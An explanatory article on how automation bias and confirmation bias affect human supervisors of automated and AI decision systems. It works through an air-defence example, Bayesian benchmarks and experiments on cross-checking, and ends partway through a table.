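# Confirmation bias and automation bias in human supervision of autonomous decision systems

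## The supervisor's task and the two biases

Organisations that use machines to classify, recommend or act with little human help often appoint a supervisor to watch for mistakes. These systems range from cockpit alarms to AI models, and the supervisor can accept their output, check it or override it. Supervision protects people only if the supervisor catches the errors, and psychologists have described two tendencies that make this harder. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of seeking information carefully, which leads the supervisor to adopt the system's errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A supervisor who believes from the start that the system is accurate may show both biases in a single decision.

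### A hostile label and a civil reply

Suppose a supervisor sits at an air-defence console on a warship. Radar detects an aircraft, and the system opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position and movement. The aircraft is approaching fast from an airfield that airlines share with an enemy air force, and the system labels the track hostile. But the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers identification queries, has replied with a civil code. That reply is a contrary observation, meaning information available to the supervisor that conflicts with the system's output. The aircraft is an airliner, but the supervisor cannot be sure of that.

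*Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* describes earlier research which found that naval officers classified contacts with templates built from twenty-two factors. Signal emissions, course, speed, altitude, point of origin and the response to an "identification friend or foe" query were among the most important, and each had a range of values typical of friendly, neutral and hostile aircraft. A one-word label compresses all of this and does not show how close the call was. The designers of the display partly determine how much of the other information the supervisor sees. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher drew up guidelines for such a display from studies of how the US Navy assesses air threats.

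Cross-checking means looking at independent information that could show the output is wrong. The supervisor can query the transponder again, compare the track with known air routes, watch whether the aircraft climbs or descends, or call it by radio. Overriding means relabelling the track or refusing permission to fire. Every check takes seconds, during which the aircraft comes closer. A civil code doesn't prove that the aircraft is civilian, because a hostile pilot could transmit one. How far the supervisor should trust the label over the code depends on how reliable each is. Real crews have faced such conflicts, and some have shot down aircraft they should have spared.

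### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from research on pilots in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) quotes the best-known definition, from a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In this case, the pilot looks at the alert panel and skips the instruments, which take longer to check.

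*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, defines the two kinds of error that result. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong output without verifying it or despite other indications against it. Firing on the airliner would be a commission error. Overlooking a real attacker because the system raised no alert, even though the attacker's emissions were on the screen, would be an omission error.

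An experiment in Skitka's report measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. At six other points, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times out of six, and only one student never followed any of them.

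Students who used the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. Automation bias can therefore occur with a system that improves performance overall, which is one reason people keep relying on such systems. The right answer was also unusually clear in this experiment because the students knew their instruments were infallible, whereas air-defence supervisors have no such guarantee for transponder readings.

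Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a supervisor who accepts a wrong output is biased only if there was accessible evidence against it. A pilot who follows a faulty instruction that nothing contradicts makes the same error without being biased. Evidence is accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the conflict with reasonable effort. If the civil code sat three menus deep while the supervisor handled a dozen other tracks, the fault would lie with the display or the workload. They also distinguish two forms of automation bias that can lead to the same commission error. In "weak" automation bias, people never consult the contrary evidence, as when a supervisor fires without looking at the transponder reply. In "strong" automation bias, people attend to the evidence and follow the system anyway, as when a supervisor reads the reply and still fires.

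### Confirmation bias

In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, expectations or working hypothesis. He uses the term for unwitting behaviour. People with the bias think they are weighing the evidence fairly, unlike a defence lawyer who presents only the helpful facts as part of the job. People show the bias even when testing hypotheses they have no reason to care about, so a supervisor can show it without wanting the system to be proved right.

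Confirmation bias can begin with the search for evidence. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, the experimenter presents the numbers 2-4-6 and asks for the rule behind them. Participants propose further triplets and learn whether each one fits. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only successive even numbers. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", every triplet they propose fits, so they don't learn that their guess is wrong. A supervisor does much the same by checking the aircraft's speed and course, which fit an attack, but not its transponder reply. Nickerson also reports Wetherick's objection that the choice of a test does not reveal the tester's purpose. Someone who proposes 3-5-7 may want to confirm "increasing by two" or to eliminate "even numbers". Likewise, a supervisor who studies the course display may be trying to prove the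 label wrong.

People can interpret evidence in a biased way even when they searched for it impartially. Darley and Gross (1983), whose study Nickerson describes, showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. Viewers who believed that the child came from a wealthy background rated her performance above grade level, and those who believed she came from a poor background rated it below. Similarly, a supervisor who would find the civil code reassuring on an unlabelled track may take it for a disguise on a track labelled hostile. It is reasonable to consider that possibility, but the supervisor is biased if they give the code less weight than its reliability warrants because it conflicts with the label, or give another observation too much weight because it agrees. Both errors can be called selective evaluation.

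The remaining form of confirmation bias is biased recall. Nickerson's main definition omits it, but FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research, includes recall alongside seeking and interpreting, and Nickerson's review gives evidence for it. When Deanna Kuhn asked children and young adults to recall their theories and the evidence they had seen, they tended to remember the two as agreeing more closely than they had. Some misremembered the evidence and others the theory. A supervisor might recall the aircraft as descending when the display had shown it climbing or, over a longer period, remember the system's good calls and forget its false alarms.

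The two biases overlap, and some definitions of automation bias already cover confirmation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues quote one by Cummings, on which automation bias occurs when a person "disregards or does not search for contradictory information" after accepting a computer's solution as correct. This describes biased search and biased interpretation, applied to a hypothesis that came from the computer. It is more useful to define automation bias as substituting the output for one's own inquiry, and confirmation bias as one-sidedness in whatever inquiry remains. A supervisor who accepts the hostile label and looks at nothing else shows only automation bias, having ignored the agreeing readings as well as the contrary one. A supervisor who starts from the label, examines speed and course carefully, and then dismisses the civil code shows both. An experiment can distinguish these supervisors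 only if it gives them both agreeing and contrary observations and records what they do with each.

### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Complacency is too little monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on radio traffic without checking the track list is complacent, even if every label on the list is correct. Automation bias, by contrast, concerns decisions that people base on a system's output. The two overlap, since poor monitoring produces omission errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the weak automation bias they describe resembles complacency.

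Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an initial value. Suppose the system displays a 90 per cent probability that the aircraft is hostile, the other readings justify 50, and the supervisor settles on 80. That could be anchoring, and it could happen just as easily if a colleague had given the figure. To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher would have to show that the same number influences the supervisor more when it comes from a machine. A reference entry on behavioural economics, also titled *Confirmation bias*, lists anchoring among the unmotivated processes that researchers have linked to confirmation bias, so these two categories are not fully separate either.

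Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a system's output when they should follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on people who discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgment. For example, a supervisor who saw the system mistake a helicopter for a missile last week might dismiss a correct hostile label for that reason alone. Telling supervisors to distrust the system, as a remedy for automation bias, will prevent some commission errors but also cause some needless overrides.

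### From belief to error

The claim that the two biases work together is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. The supervisor believes that the system is accurate.
2. The system's output therefore becomes the supervisor's working hypothesis.
3. The supervisor seeks contrary observations less, and gives less credit to the ones that turn up.
4. When the output is wrong, the error passes.
5. The belief that the system is accurate survives, and the next decision starts from it.

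Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Confirmation Bias* that merely knowing an AI model is usually right might bias the people who evaluate its answers enough to weaken their oversight. They recruited 106 freelancers to judge the answers that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, gave to difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. After researching the questions online, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

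That result fits the chain, but it would also fit a chain with a link missing. The participants may have looked only for pages that agreed with the model, or found pages that disagreed and given them little weight. Or the topics may have been so hard that even honest research misled them. Confidence would rise in each case, so every link needs its own evidence.

The claim about seeking and crediting combines two behaviors that can occur separately. To distinguish them, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They did this eighteen times, with the reliabilities varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01, and they mostly followed whichever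 source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had made errors because they failed to check the instruments, not because they checked and discounted them. This is good evidence about people who are given both readings and both reliabilities on paper, but weaker evidence about a supervisor who must estimate the reliabilities under pressure. Jovchevski and colleagues cite other experiments in which people followed a system despite their own contrary assessment.

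The opening premise also needs care. Believed accuracy, meaning how often the supervisor thinks the system is right, can differ from actual accuracy, so researchers have to measure it separately. Skitka did so with a questionnaire after the simulated flights. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong recommendations made fewer errors of both kinds, with correlations of −0.35 for omission and −0.44 for commission. (A summary sentence in the report reverses this relationship.) The chain requires a relationship in this direction, but the students answered after they had finished, and someone who never checks the aid is unlikely to discover its mistakes. A high opinion of the aid could therefore be a result of blind reliance as easily as a cause.

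### Belief about the system and belief about the case

Discussions of bias often conflate two beliefs that a supervisor may bring to the console. One is that the system is accurate over many tracks, and the other is that a particular aircraft is hostile. A supervisor who trusts the system may have no opinion about an aircraft until the system labels it. Another, who has read an intelligence warning of an attack that night, may suspect every approaching aircraft while doubting the system's accuracy.

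These two people may both accept the hostile label and explain away the civil code. If the system changed its label to civil, the supervisor who trusts the system would probably accept the new label, whereas the one who expects an attack would resist it and might start finding fault with the software. An experiment in which the system's output always matches the participant's suspicion cannot show which belief is driving the participant's behavior.

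The civil code is direct evidence against the belief that this aircraft is hostile, but very weak evidence against the belief that the system is accurate, because an accurate system still makes occasional mistakes and this may be one of them. A supervisor can therefore reject the label and consistently keep a high opinion of the system. A supervisor who misses this may defend a single label as though the system's whole record depended on it.

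## When it is reasonable to trust the system over an observation

A supervisor who keeps the system's "hostile" label on an aircraft after reading a civilian transponder code may be biased, or may have weighed the evidence correctly. If the system is nearly always right and transponder replies are often wrong, the system will be right in most cases where the two conflict. A critic who calls the supervisor biased needs a numerical estimate of how confident the supervisor should still be in the label after reading the code.

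### The Bayesian benchmark

The Bayesian benchmark is the degree of belief that results from combining the system's output and the observations according to how reliable each is, using Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

Suppose that half of the aircraft approaching the warship are hostile. The system correctly labels 95 per cent of both hostile and non-hostile aircraft, and the transponder reply indicates the right category 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a reply is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong. Among 1,000 aircraft, the reply wrongly contradicts 190 of the system's 950 correct labels and rightly contradicts 40 of its 50 incorrect ones. The system is therefore right in 190 of the 230 conflicts, or 83 per cent.

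The same calculation works for any accuracy r of the system and any accuracy s of an observation that conflicts with it:

odds that the system is right = r/(1 − r) × (1 − s)/s

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The label alone gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The civil code multiplies these odds by 0.20/0.80, which leaves 4.75 to 1, a probability of 0.83. Every further independent observation of the same quality divides the odds by four. The table gives the probability that the label is right after each observation, along with two variations.

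| Contrary observations | System 95% accurate | System 70% accurate | System 95% accurate, supervisor marks each observation down to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

With the accurate system, the supervisor should still believe the label after one contrary observation, consider it only slightly more likely to be right than wrong after two, and reject it after three. The first observation should still lower the supervisor's confidence in the label, because it raises the chance that the aircraft is an airliner from 5 per cent to 17 per cent.

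The 95 per cent accuracy figure has to hold in the current conditions. If the manufacturer measured it over open ocean, the system might be right only 70 per cent of the time in a crowded strait. A single civil code would then lower the probability that the label is correct to 0.37. A supervisor who still assumes 95 per cent accuracy will calculate 0.83. They have weighed the observation correctly, but their estimate of the system's accuracy is wrong, and that estimate depends on what they have learned about the system over many cases.

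The even split between hostile and civil aircraft matters just as much. If only one aircraft in twenty is hostile, a hostile label from the 95 per cent system is right half the time, because the many civil aircraft produce as many false alarms as the few hostile ones produce correct labels. One civil code then lowers the probability of an attack to 0.20.

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* uses an everyday example to argue that people can look biased while reasoning normally. If a friend in Berkeley reports a coyote outside her house, a listener believes her. If she reports a polar bear, the listener assumes that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. It is reasonable to accept the report that fits existing beliefs and reject the one that doesn't, provided the listener also becomes slightly less sure that Berkeley has no polar bears.

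### Counting the prior belief twice

The last column of the table shows selective evaluation. This supervisor treats each contrary observation as 60 per cent reliable because it conflicts with the system. After three such observations, the supervisor still gives the label a probability of 0.85, compared with the benchmark of 0.23. It would take eight to bring the probability below 0.5.

Because the system is nearly always right, the supervisor can reasonably conclude that the civil code is probably false. After one observation, the probability of that is 0.83. This figure already includes the supervisor's trust in the system, which entered the calculation as odds of 19 to 1. A supervisor who gives the code less weight because it is probably false, and then combines it with the same 19 to 1, counts the system's accuracy twice. The advice in Slate Star Codex to "heavily discount the evidence"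 invites this mistake, since a strong prior belief already limits how much the evidence changes the conclusion.

The reliability of a transponder reply depends on transponders and the aircraft that carry them. If intelligence officers learn that enemy pilots have begun to transmit civil codes, the supervisor should trust those codes less, whatever label the system has put on the track.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, call this "double updating". In their model, a person trying to find out whether A or B is true receives some clear signals for each and some ambiguous signals that carry no information. The person interprets each ambiguous signal as favouring whichever answer currently seems likelier, and remembers only the interpretation. In their worked example, A is true and a clear signal is right two times in three. Two people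 see the same opening sequence of three signals for A, one for B, three ambiguous ones and one blank. Someone who starts with a probability of 3/4 for A ends at 96/97, while someone who starts at 1/4 ends at 1/7, further from the truth than before. If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, they would have reached 12/13 and 4/7, and both would have leaned towards A.

A civil code is a fairly clear signal, but much of what reaches an air-defence console is ambiguous. A garbled radio reply or a slight change of altitude could come from an attacker or an airliner. A supervisor who starts from the label and counts each of these as evidence of "hostile" can grow more certain even though the evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

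In *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018) tested whether people reason like this, using 255 online participants. Participants read that two fictional nations had each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. Another missile then detonated on their border, and nobody could tell whose it was. The researchers asked whether participants wanted to change their estimate of either nation's proficiency.

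Both estimates should rise, because either nation may have fired the missile. The stronger nation is more likely to have fired it, but a success by the weaker one would raise its estimate more, and the researchers treated an equal rise for both as the correct answer. In the control group, 13.9 per cent gave that answer. Another 12.5 per cent raised both estimates but raised the stronger nation's more, which the researchers interpreted as double updating. The most common response, given by 34.7 per cent, was to raise only the stronger nation's estimate, as if that nation had certainly fired the missile. Another 20.8 per cent changed neither estimate.

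The evidence for double updating here is weaker than it looks. The researchers calculated the equal rise for nations with two and four successes, but gave participants nations with one and four. Under Bayes' theorem, someone with no earlier opinion of either nation should then raise the stronger by about 3.0 percentage points and the weaker by about 2.4. It is therefore defensible to raise the stronger nation a little more, but not to raise it alone, as a third of the group did.

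These participants had treated a probability as a yes-or-no fact, even though they could think in probabilities. When one group had to state the chances first, their average answer was 77.7 per cent for the stronger nation, close to the 80 per cent that Dewitt and colleagues counted as correct. Yet about a third of the people who gave such probabilities then raised their estimate only for the stronger nation.

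For a supervisor, this kind of rounding could be worse than a steady discount. Suppose the supervisor dismisses the first civil code as a transponder fault and returns to 0.95. The second code brings the label down to 0.83 again, and so does the third. If the supervisor returns to 0.95 after each one, contrary observations will never add up to a reason for overriding, however many there are.

### Observations that share a sensor

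The benchmark assumes that observations are independent, and this is the assumption most likely to fail on real consoles. If a transponder fault persists for as long as the aircraft is in range, the second and third replies add no evidence, and the supervisor's confidence in the label should stay at 0.83 instead of falling to 0.23. A supervisor who keeps the label after three civil codes might therefore be biased, or might know that transponder faults can persist.

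An observation may also share a source of error with the system. Suppose that clutter on a common radar sometimes causes errors in both, so that both are wrong about three aircraft in 100 instead of the one expected if their errors were independent. The system's overall accuracy is still 95 per cent and the observation's is still 80 per cent. An agreeing observation then raises the probability that the system's label is correct from 0.95 to only 0.96, whereas an independent one would raise it to 0.99. A conflicting observation lowers it to 0.89 instead of 0.83, because the observation is right less often when the system is wrong. A supervisor who overlooks the shared radar will overestimate how much agreement supports the label and how much conflict counts against it.

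Even experts overlook the fact that an AI's prediction and their own judgment can rest on the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that had seen only the same X-ray. Of the statistical models the researchers compared, the one that best fitted the radiologists' judgments assumed that they treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, they gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.88. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy.

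### Believing the label and acting on it

None of this settles whether the supervisor should fire, because a 0.83 probability that the aircraft is hostile leaves a 0.17 probability that it is full of passengers.

Agarwal and colleagues state the usual rule for decisions of this kind: a person acts only if the odds exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. On the warship, a false positive means shooting down an airliner, and a false negative means letting an attacker through. If the commander considers the first ten times worse, firing requires odds above 10 to 1, or a probability above about 0.91. The hostile label alone gives odds of 19 to 1, which is enough to fire, but one civil code lowers them to 4.75 to 1, which is not. The supervisor should then hold fire while still believing that the aircraft is probably hostile.

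The rule can also justify following a label that is probably wrong. With the 70 per cent system and one civil code, the odds of an attack are about 0.58 to 1. A commander who thinks a missed attacker is twice as bad as a downed airliner would fire at any odds above 0.5 to 1, and so would fire here. Many people will find that weighting appalling, but they are objecting to the commander's values. An observer who sees only the launch cannot tell whether the commander acted on those values or failed to take in the civil code.

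Whether a check is worth making also depends on how much harm each error and the delay would cause. If a missed attacker counts as one unit of harm and a downed airliner as ten, firing on the 95 per cent label alone carries an expected harm of 0.05 × 10, or 0.50. Reading the transponder first, and holding fire if it returns a civil code, reduces that to 0.29, of which 0.19 comes from attackers with a misleading code and 0.10 from airliners whose reply looks hostile. The check is therefore worthwhile if the few seconds it takes add less than 0.21 units of expected harm.

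Suppose the two errors are equally bad. The supervisor should then fire at any odds above 1 to 1, and one civil code still leaves the odds at 4.75 to 1. If there is time for only one check, no result could change the decision, so a supervisor who skips the check loses nothing. This conclusion depends on treating the two errors as equal, but it shows that a skipped check is not in itself evidence of bias.

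Researchers on monitoring have made the same point about complacency. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* quantifies the losses from how people in a flight simulation divide their attention between an automated task and other tasks, so their monitoring can be compared with the best strategy. By that standard, people who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the explanation that they had grown complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who say more bluntly that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

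### When seeking confirmation is the best search

When a supervisor has time to consult only one more source, the best choice can be the one that tends to support the label, even though choosing it looks like a clear case of confirmation bias. Montanari and Nunnari (2024) show this with a short model in *Audi Alteram Partem*.

A supervisor might hear from a lookout who reports "hostile" when unsure and an air-traffic liaison officer who reports "civil" when unsure. Both report the truth when they know it. Following the lookout therefore leads to mistakes about civil aircraft the lookout could not identify, while following the liaison officer leads to mistakes about hostile aircraft the officer could not identify. If the supervisor already thinks the aircraft is probably hostile, following the liaison officer is riskier, because there are far more hostile aircraft than civil ones to misidentify.

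In general, let π be the prior probability of the likelier state. Let λ be the share of cases in which a source is uninformed and falls back on its default report. Montanari and Nunnari prove that the source leaning against the prior is the better choice only if

λ(against) < ((1 − π)/π) × λ(for)

At a prior of 0.95, the fraction on the right is 1/19, so the liaison officer is worth consulting first only if the officer is unsure less than one-nineteenth as often as the lookout. Consulting the lookout first can still refute the label. A lookout who leans towards "hostile" reports "civil" only when they know it is true, so that report settles the matter.

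In the model, a correct guess earns the same reward in both states. If downing an airliner is ten times worse than missing an attacker, the fraction becomes 10/19, and the liaison officer is the better choice if the officer is unsure about half as often as the lookout. A supervisor with lives at stake therefore has more reason to seek contrary sources than the basic model implies.

A similar defence exists for everyday testing. A comment beneath the Slate Star Codex essay quotes the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who point out that someone who believes their keys are in their trousers will learn more by looking there than in their jacket. In their view, participants in Wason's number task were using a sound habit that Wason had designed the task to defeat.

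Montanari and Nunnari tested their model on 201 people. A computer drew a ball from an urn holding mostly blue balls, and participants earned a dollar if they guessed its colour correctly in a randomly chosen round. Before guessing, they had to consult either a "blue expert", who reported blue when uninformed, or a "red expert", who reported red when uninformed. The researchers varied the share of blue balls and the experts' reliability.

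| Blue balls in ten | Share of experts uninformed (blue / red) | Better choice | Chose the blue expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% / 50% | Blue | 66.3% |
| 8 | 50% / 50% | Blue | 70.2% |
| 6 | 70% / 30% | Red | 24.0% |
| 8 | 70% / 30% | Blue | 24.3% |

When the experts were equally reliable, most people consulted the one who leaned towards the more likely colour. This was the right choice, although an observer might have called it confirmation bias. In about a third of decisions, participants made the mistake of consulting the other expert. When the red expert was more reliable, participants consulted that expert in three quarters of decisions, whether the urn held six blue balls or eight. They seem to have followed the rule of thumb "ask the more reliable source" and neglected how likely blue was to begin with. With eight blue balls, their guesses were 3.4 percentage points less accurate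 than if they had said "blue" every time, although a gap of that size could be chance.

So these participants sought too little confirmation, but they did resist contrary evidence once they had it. A report of "red" from a blue expert is conclusive, yet participants followed it only 82.8 per cent of the time, even though they had no stake in either colour and knew all the probabilities. The model's defence of confirmatory search therefore does not extend to how people used the answer.

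### What an experiment must measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the definition of over-reliance that many researchers use: accepting incorrect AI advice. This definition depends on the decision's outcome. In the example of 1,000 aircraft, a supervisor who follows the benchmark and cares equally about both kinds of error will side with the system in all 230 conflicts and be wrong in 40. Those 40 count as over-reliance, even though the supervisor could not have distinguished them from the other 190 with the information available.

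Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, object to this way of scoring. Taking an umbrella because rain is forecast is not a mistake, even if the day turns out dry. They argue that researchers may attribute poor performance to bias only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. That includes how the signals relate to the truth and how the researchers will score the answers. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, but only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in even one condition. Skitka's written engine-fire scenario, which stated the reliability of the computer and of the gauges, came much closer to meeting this requirement than most studies.

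Experimenters also need to know what participants would have decided alone. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's initial decision and the AI's advice agree. Researchers often record how many people switch to the advice, or how far they shift towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats these measures as descriptions of reliance, and says it is harder to measure whether that reliance was appropriate.

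In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) take the cases where a person and an AI disagree and compute how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would choose the AI. Someone who chooses it more often over-relies. But a person can choose the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker and do so in the wrong cases, so the framework separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Participants followed the AI too often, but this caused little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

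Final choices can hide selective evaluation. After one contrary observation, a supervisor who follows the benchmark assigns the label a probability of 0.83, while one who discounts the observation assigns it 0.93. If wrongly keeping the label is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, both supervisors keep it. An experiment that shows each participant one contrary reading and records only a yes or no will therefore find no difference between them. To detect the difference, researchers have to ask for probabilities, as Agarwal and colleagues did alongside their radiologists' treatment decisions, or present enough contrary observations that the two supervisors make different choices.

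Before showing the system's output, researchers also need to find out how accurate participants think the system is in these conditions, how reliable they think the other source is, and whether they expect the two to fail together. A participant who rates a transponder reply as 60 per cent reliable before seeing any label may be mistaken about transponders. A participant who rates it as 80 per cent reliable beforehand, but treats it as 60 per cent reliable only when it conflicts with the label, is evaluating the evidence selectively.

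Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment can strictly rule out Bayesian updating, because participants may have background beliefs that nobody asked about. A participant might suspect, for instance, that the experimenter had planted the contrary reading as a trick. Measuring more of these beliefs leaves fewer such explanations. A study that measures none of them can show that people deferred to a faulty system, but not that they were biased in doing so.

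## How belief in the system reduces checking and noticing

A supervisor has to take in a civil transponder code before they can give it too little weight. Some supervisors who follow a wrong label never open the transponder display. Others open it but could not say a moment later what it showed. Some later remember a reading that supported the label, although no such reading appeared. An observer who sees only the final decision cannot distinguish any of these supervisors from one who weighed the code and dismissed it, so researchers have to record what supervisors look at and ask them what they saw.

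### The life-support experiments

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported two experiments with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system regulated oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor failed, which set off an alarm. The participant then had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the participant controlled the affected part by hand. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the manual work continued. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

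Most participants had an automated aid that diagnosed each fault. They could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each hidden until clicked and then shown for ten seconds. The researchers logged the clicks to see what each participant had looked at.

The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis of each fault beyond doubt. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two control actions, whose effects would show which of two possible causes was the real one. A cross-check was complete if the participant took all of these steps between the alarm and their first repair order. The researchers counted useful but unnecessary readings separately.

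For the first experiment, the researchers split 56 engineering students into four equal groups. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid only diagnosed faults, the third group's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's carried out those actions once the participant agreed. They warned everyone with an aid that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

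Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis: six of the 14 whose aid only diagnosed, seven of the 14 whose aid also listed actions, and five of the 14 whose aid carried them out. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Thirteen of the 14 participants without an aid identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. The aid had helped on the earlier faults, when participants with it were right almost every time, compared with about 91 per cent of the time for those without it.

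Only seven of these 18 people had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

Over the session, participants as a group opened fewer of the merely useful readings but kept completing about 93.5 per cent of the necessary checking steps. Manzey and colleagues regard this as efficient, because participants had learned which readings mattered. Completion did fall when checks took more work, from 97.6 per cent for the simplest faults to 91.1 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest faults, participants whose aid carried out the repairs tended to leave out the control actions.

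While the aid was right, the people who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as those who missed it. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the second group had looked at the numbers without processing them. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. They also cited a flight-simulator study by Sarter and colleagues, in which pilots looked at the indicator showing the mode of their flight management system and still made errors about the mode.

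Reading times can't show whether participants noticed the contradiction, because someone who noticed it and dismissed it at once would not have slowed down either. The second experiment therefore asked participants what they had seen.

### Three routes to a commission error

In this experiment, 88 engineering students all used the aid that carried out repairs. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected it. The researchers then asked participants what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how those readings related to each other. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, explains how they combined these answers with the click log to separate three routes to the error.

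| Route | Click log | Answers afterwards | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | At least one necessary reading unopened | Not needed for the classification | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | All necessary readings opened | Participant cannot correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Active discounting | All necessary readings opened | Participant correctly reports the contradiction | 1 |

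Only one of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had knowingly gone against the evidence, and that person could give no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

This is a test of memory, so it measures noticing only indirectly. People who rejected the diagnosis had a good reason to remember the reading that had changed their minds. Someone who accepted it might have seen the same reading, dismissed it and forgotten it before being asked about it. The short delay makes forgetting less likely. Still, the evidence for looking without seeing rests on four people here and on the reading times in the first experiment.

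Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The flow would have been standard if the aid's diagnosis had been correct.

After the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues argued that confirmation bias was an unlikely explanation because their participants were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone studied a low reading and then dismissed it. But participants may have expected a standard flow because of the diagnosis, glanced at the display and thought they saw one. They would then have counted contrary evidence as support, which is biased interpretation at a very early stage.

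Alternatively, inattentive people may simply say "standard" about any gauge. Researchers could test this by having the aid give a wrong diagnosis that implies an abnormal flow when the actual flow is normal. If people who miss the error then remember an abnormal flow, their expectations are shaping what they report.

Incomplete cross-checking accounted for seven of 18 errors in the first experiment and six of 11 in the second. Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without verifying it properly. Active discounting was rare in the second experiment, but the task gave participants little opportunity for it, because the readings proved the aid wrong. By contrast, a transponder reply that is right 80 per cent of the time is not proof by itself, so a supervisor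 who notices it still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### How failures and reliable service changed checking

The second experiment also varied participants' experience with the aid before the final wrong diagnosis. For half of them, the aid failed once at the start of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final failure. The table shows how many of the 22 people in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

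| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
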